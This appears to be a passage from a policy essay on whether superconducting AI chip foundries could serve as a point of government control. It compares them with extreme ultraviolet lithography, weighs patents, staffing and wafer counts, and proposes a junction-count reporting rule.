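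If superconducting AI chips sold well, the $300 million cost would no longer be a serious obstacle for large chipmakers. They already have buildings, lithography machines and process engineers, and would have a reason to use them for these chips. The current foundry owners would then lose their control around the time it became valuable.

Some evidence suggests this would happen. SkyWater took on QuamCore's SFQ process when QuamCore was willing to pay for it, and now advertises Josephson junctions for SFQ circuits generally. In quantum computing, *US backs Anderon, GF quantum foundries as Intel targets QPUs with 18A* (Liang, 2026) describes a federal strategy of pooling scattered demand by supporting shared factories, while Intel hopes to make quantum processors on one of its advanced transistor processes. A large company can also move fairly fast. IBM set up and qualified its Josephson line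 in at most two and a half years.

Patents are one of several things that could weaken the objection. An article in the online journal Just Security argues that states can control chokepoints by denying competitors access to patents and other knowledge. But the niobium trilayer dates from 1983, so the original patents on it have expired. Patents on newer materials and logic could matter in the United States and Europe, though their owners would often earn more by licensing them than by blocking everyone. These patents would do little to stop a Chinese state institute from making chips for use in China.

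A shortage of staff is a more serious barrier, at least for a few years. New engineers need time to learn the process, and US rules restrict what American experts may teach foreigners. But people change employers, as the Herrs did when they worked on superconducting computing at three organisations, and a profitable industry could offer high salaries to staff at every existing line.

Factories may also hesitate to allow new metals. Quantum Zeitgeist's *SkyWater Technology Warns Quantum Manufacturing Must Stay Onshore for US Leadership* repeats SkyWater's statement that many foundries restrict experimentation, whereas SkyWater lets customers bring their own tools. The statement promotes SkyWater's business, but the problem is real, and money can solve it. GlobalFoundries put barium titanate and superconducting light detectors on 300-millimetre wafers for PsiQuantum, which Vidal Bustamante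 and Burke think took an investment in the tens of millions of dollars. But that line is built around one customer's needs, so a large factory's entry doesn't guarantee that everyone can use it.

The best reply to the objection is that huge demand has not made the silicon AI chip industry less concentrated. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors at more than 90%. Success gives a leading company more money to spend and more wafers to learn from. If one factory learned to make NbTiN chips with high yields, its competitors might stay behind for years.

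A successful superconducting chip might also need surprisingly few wafers. The table shows how many 300-millimetre wafers would hold the logic for 20,000 of the Herrs' arrays if every junction worked and no space were wasted.

| Density (junctions per cm²) | Area of one array (cm²) | Wafers for 20,000 arrays |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (32-bit multiplier in Lincoln's process) | 1,800 | 51,000 |
| 3.8 million (imec, 2026) | 62 | 1,750 |
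| 200 million (imec's 2023 design, half the sites used) | 1.2 | 34 |

Lincoln starts 34 wafers in about two weeks, though they are smaller and the process is far coarser. Giving each array 40 megabytes of superconducting memory would add about 280 wafers at the Herrs' projected density. Real yields would raise both numbers, perhaps by a lot. Still, sales of the chips could bring in a lot of revenue without filling a large factory, and one plant might be able to serve the whole market.

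This doesn't help the owners of today's niobium lines much. The leading factory would probably make NbTiN chips on 300-millimetre wafers, and Lincoln, AIST, SEEQC and SkyWater would have no special power over it. A low wafer count would also help a government that wanted its own supply, because one modest plant could make enough chips if the government mastered the process. Commercial success could therefore leave supply concentrated but take control away from the organisations that have it now.

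### The comparison with extreme ultraviolet lithography

The most effective control point in silicon is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and TSMC relies on them for its most advanced chips. A government that can block ASML's sales to a country can limit every advanced chip factory there, however many companies want to build one.

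Niobium lines have no machine like this. A newcomer lacks process knowledge, which it can gain by running test wafers, without waiting for a foreign company to deliver a unique tool. NbTiN circuits at imec's dimensions do need immersion scanners, but chipmakers have used these for years, including in China. A factory there has made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones without extreme ultraviolet machines.

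Cooling is not a good substitute control point either. Narang and Levine call dilution refrigerators the most critical bottleneck for superconducting quantum computers. These refrigerators need helium-3, a rare isotope that comes mostly from nuclear weapons programmes. Superconducting digital logic runs at 4 kelvin and needs neither dilution refrigerators nor helium-3. The plants that could cool a large superconducting computer are closer to those that industry and physics laboratories have used for decades.

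Superconducting chips could even weaken existing control over silicon. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further restrictions on computing hardware would give adversary countries more reason to develop an alternative. A competitive AI chip made without extreme ultraviolet lithography would be very attractive to a country that can't buy ASML's best machines. Tighter controls on silicon might therefore lead China to spend more on SIMIT's line or a successor.

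### What control would cost

Defence sponsors would probably keep more of the work secret. The added secrecy would hurt American designers as well as foreign ones, because researchers outside Lincoln learn about defects and trapped flux from its papers, and some of Lincoln's best-known circuits came from Stony Brook University.

Fewer users would slow progress on the fabrication process, because outside designers' chips help MIT Lincoln Laboratory test new features. The field already has too few people who can design large circuits. Civilian researchers and start-ups would have the most trouble getting access, since they are the least likely to have a defence sponsor. Vidal Bustamante and Burke point out that national laboratories lack the capacity and the flexibility over intellectual property that companies need to turn a prototype into a product.

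Excluding allies would also hurt the United States. The most promising process for AI chips is at imec in Belgium, partly funded by American agencies, and the United States would risk losing access to it if it closed its own lines to Europeans. SEEQC can also hardly afford to lose foreign customers. For quantum chips, Vidal Bustamante and Burke recommend that allies use each other's foundries, with allied orders helping to keep American lines in business.

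Control by defence agencies also creates a conflict of interest. The agencies that paid for Lincoln's process might be among the first to use a superconducting computer while also deciding who else could have one. Secrecy would make it hard for anyone to check whether they refused requests to protect the public or to keep their own advantage.

A reporting rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. The Commerce Department could ask American foundries to report any digital design with more than a million junctions. No superconducting digital circuit that large has worked yet, so the rule would affect few or no customers today. It would also cover large neuromorphic chips that the current AI threshold might miss.
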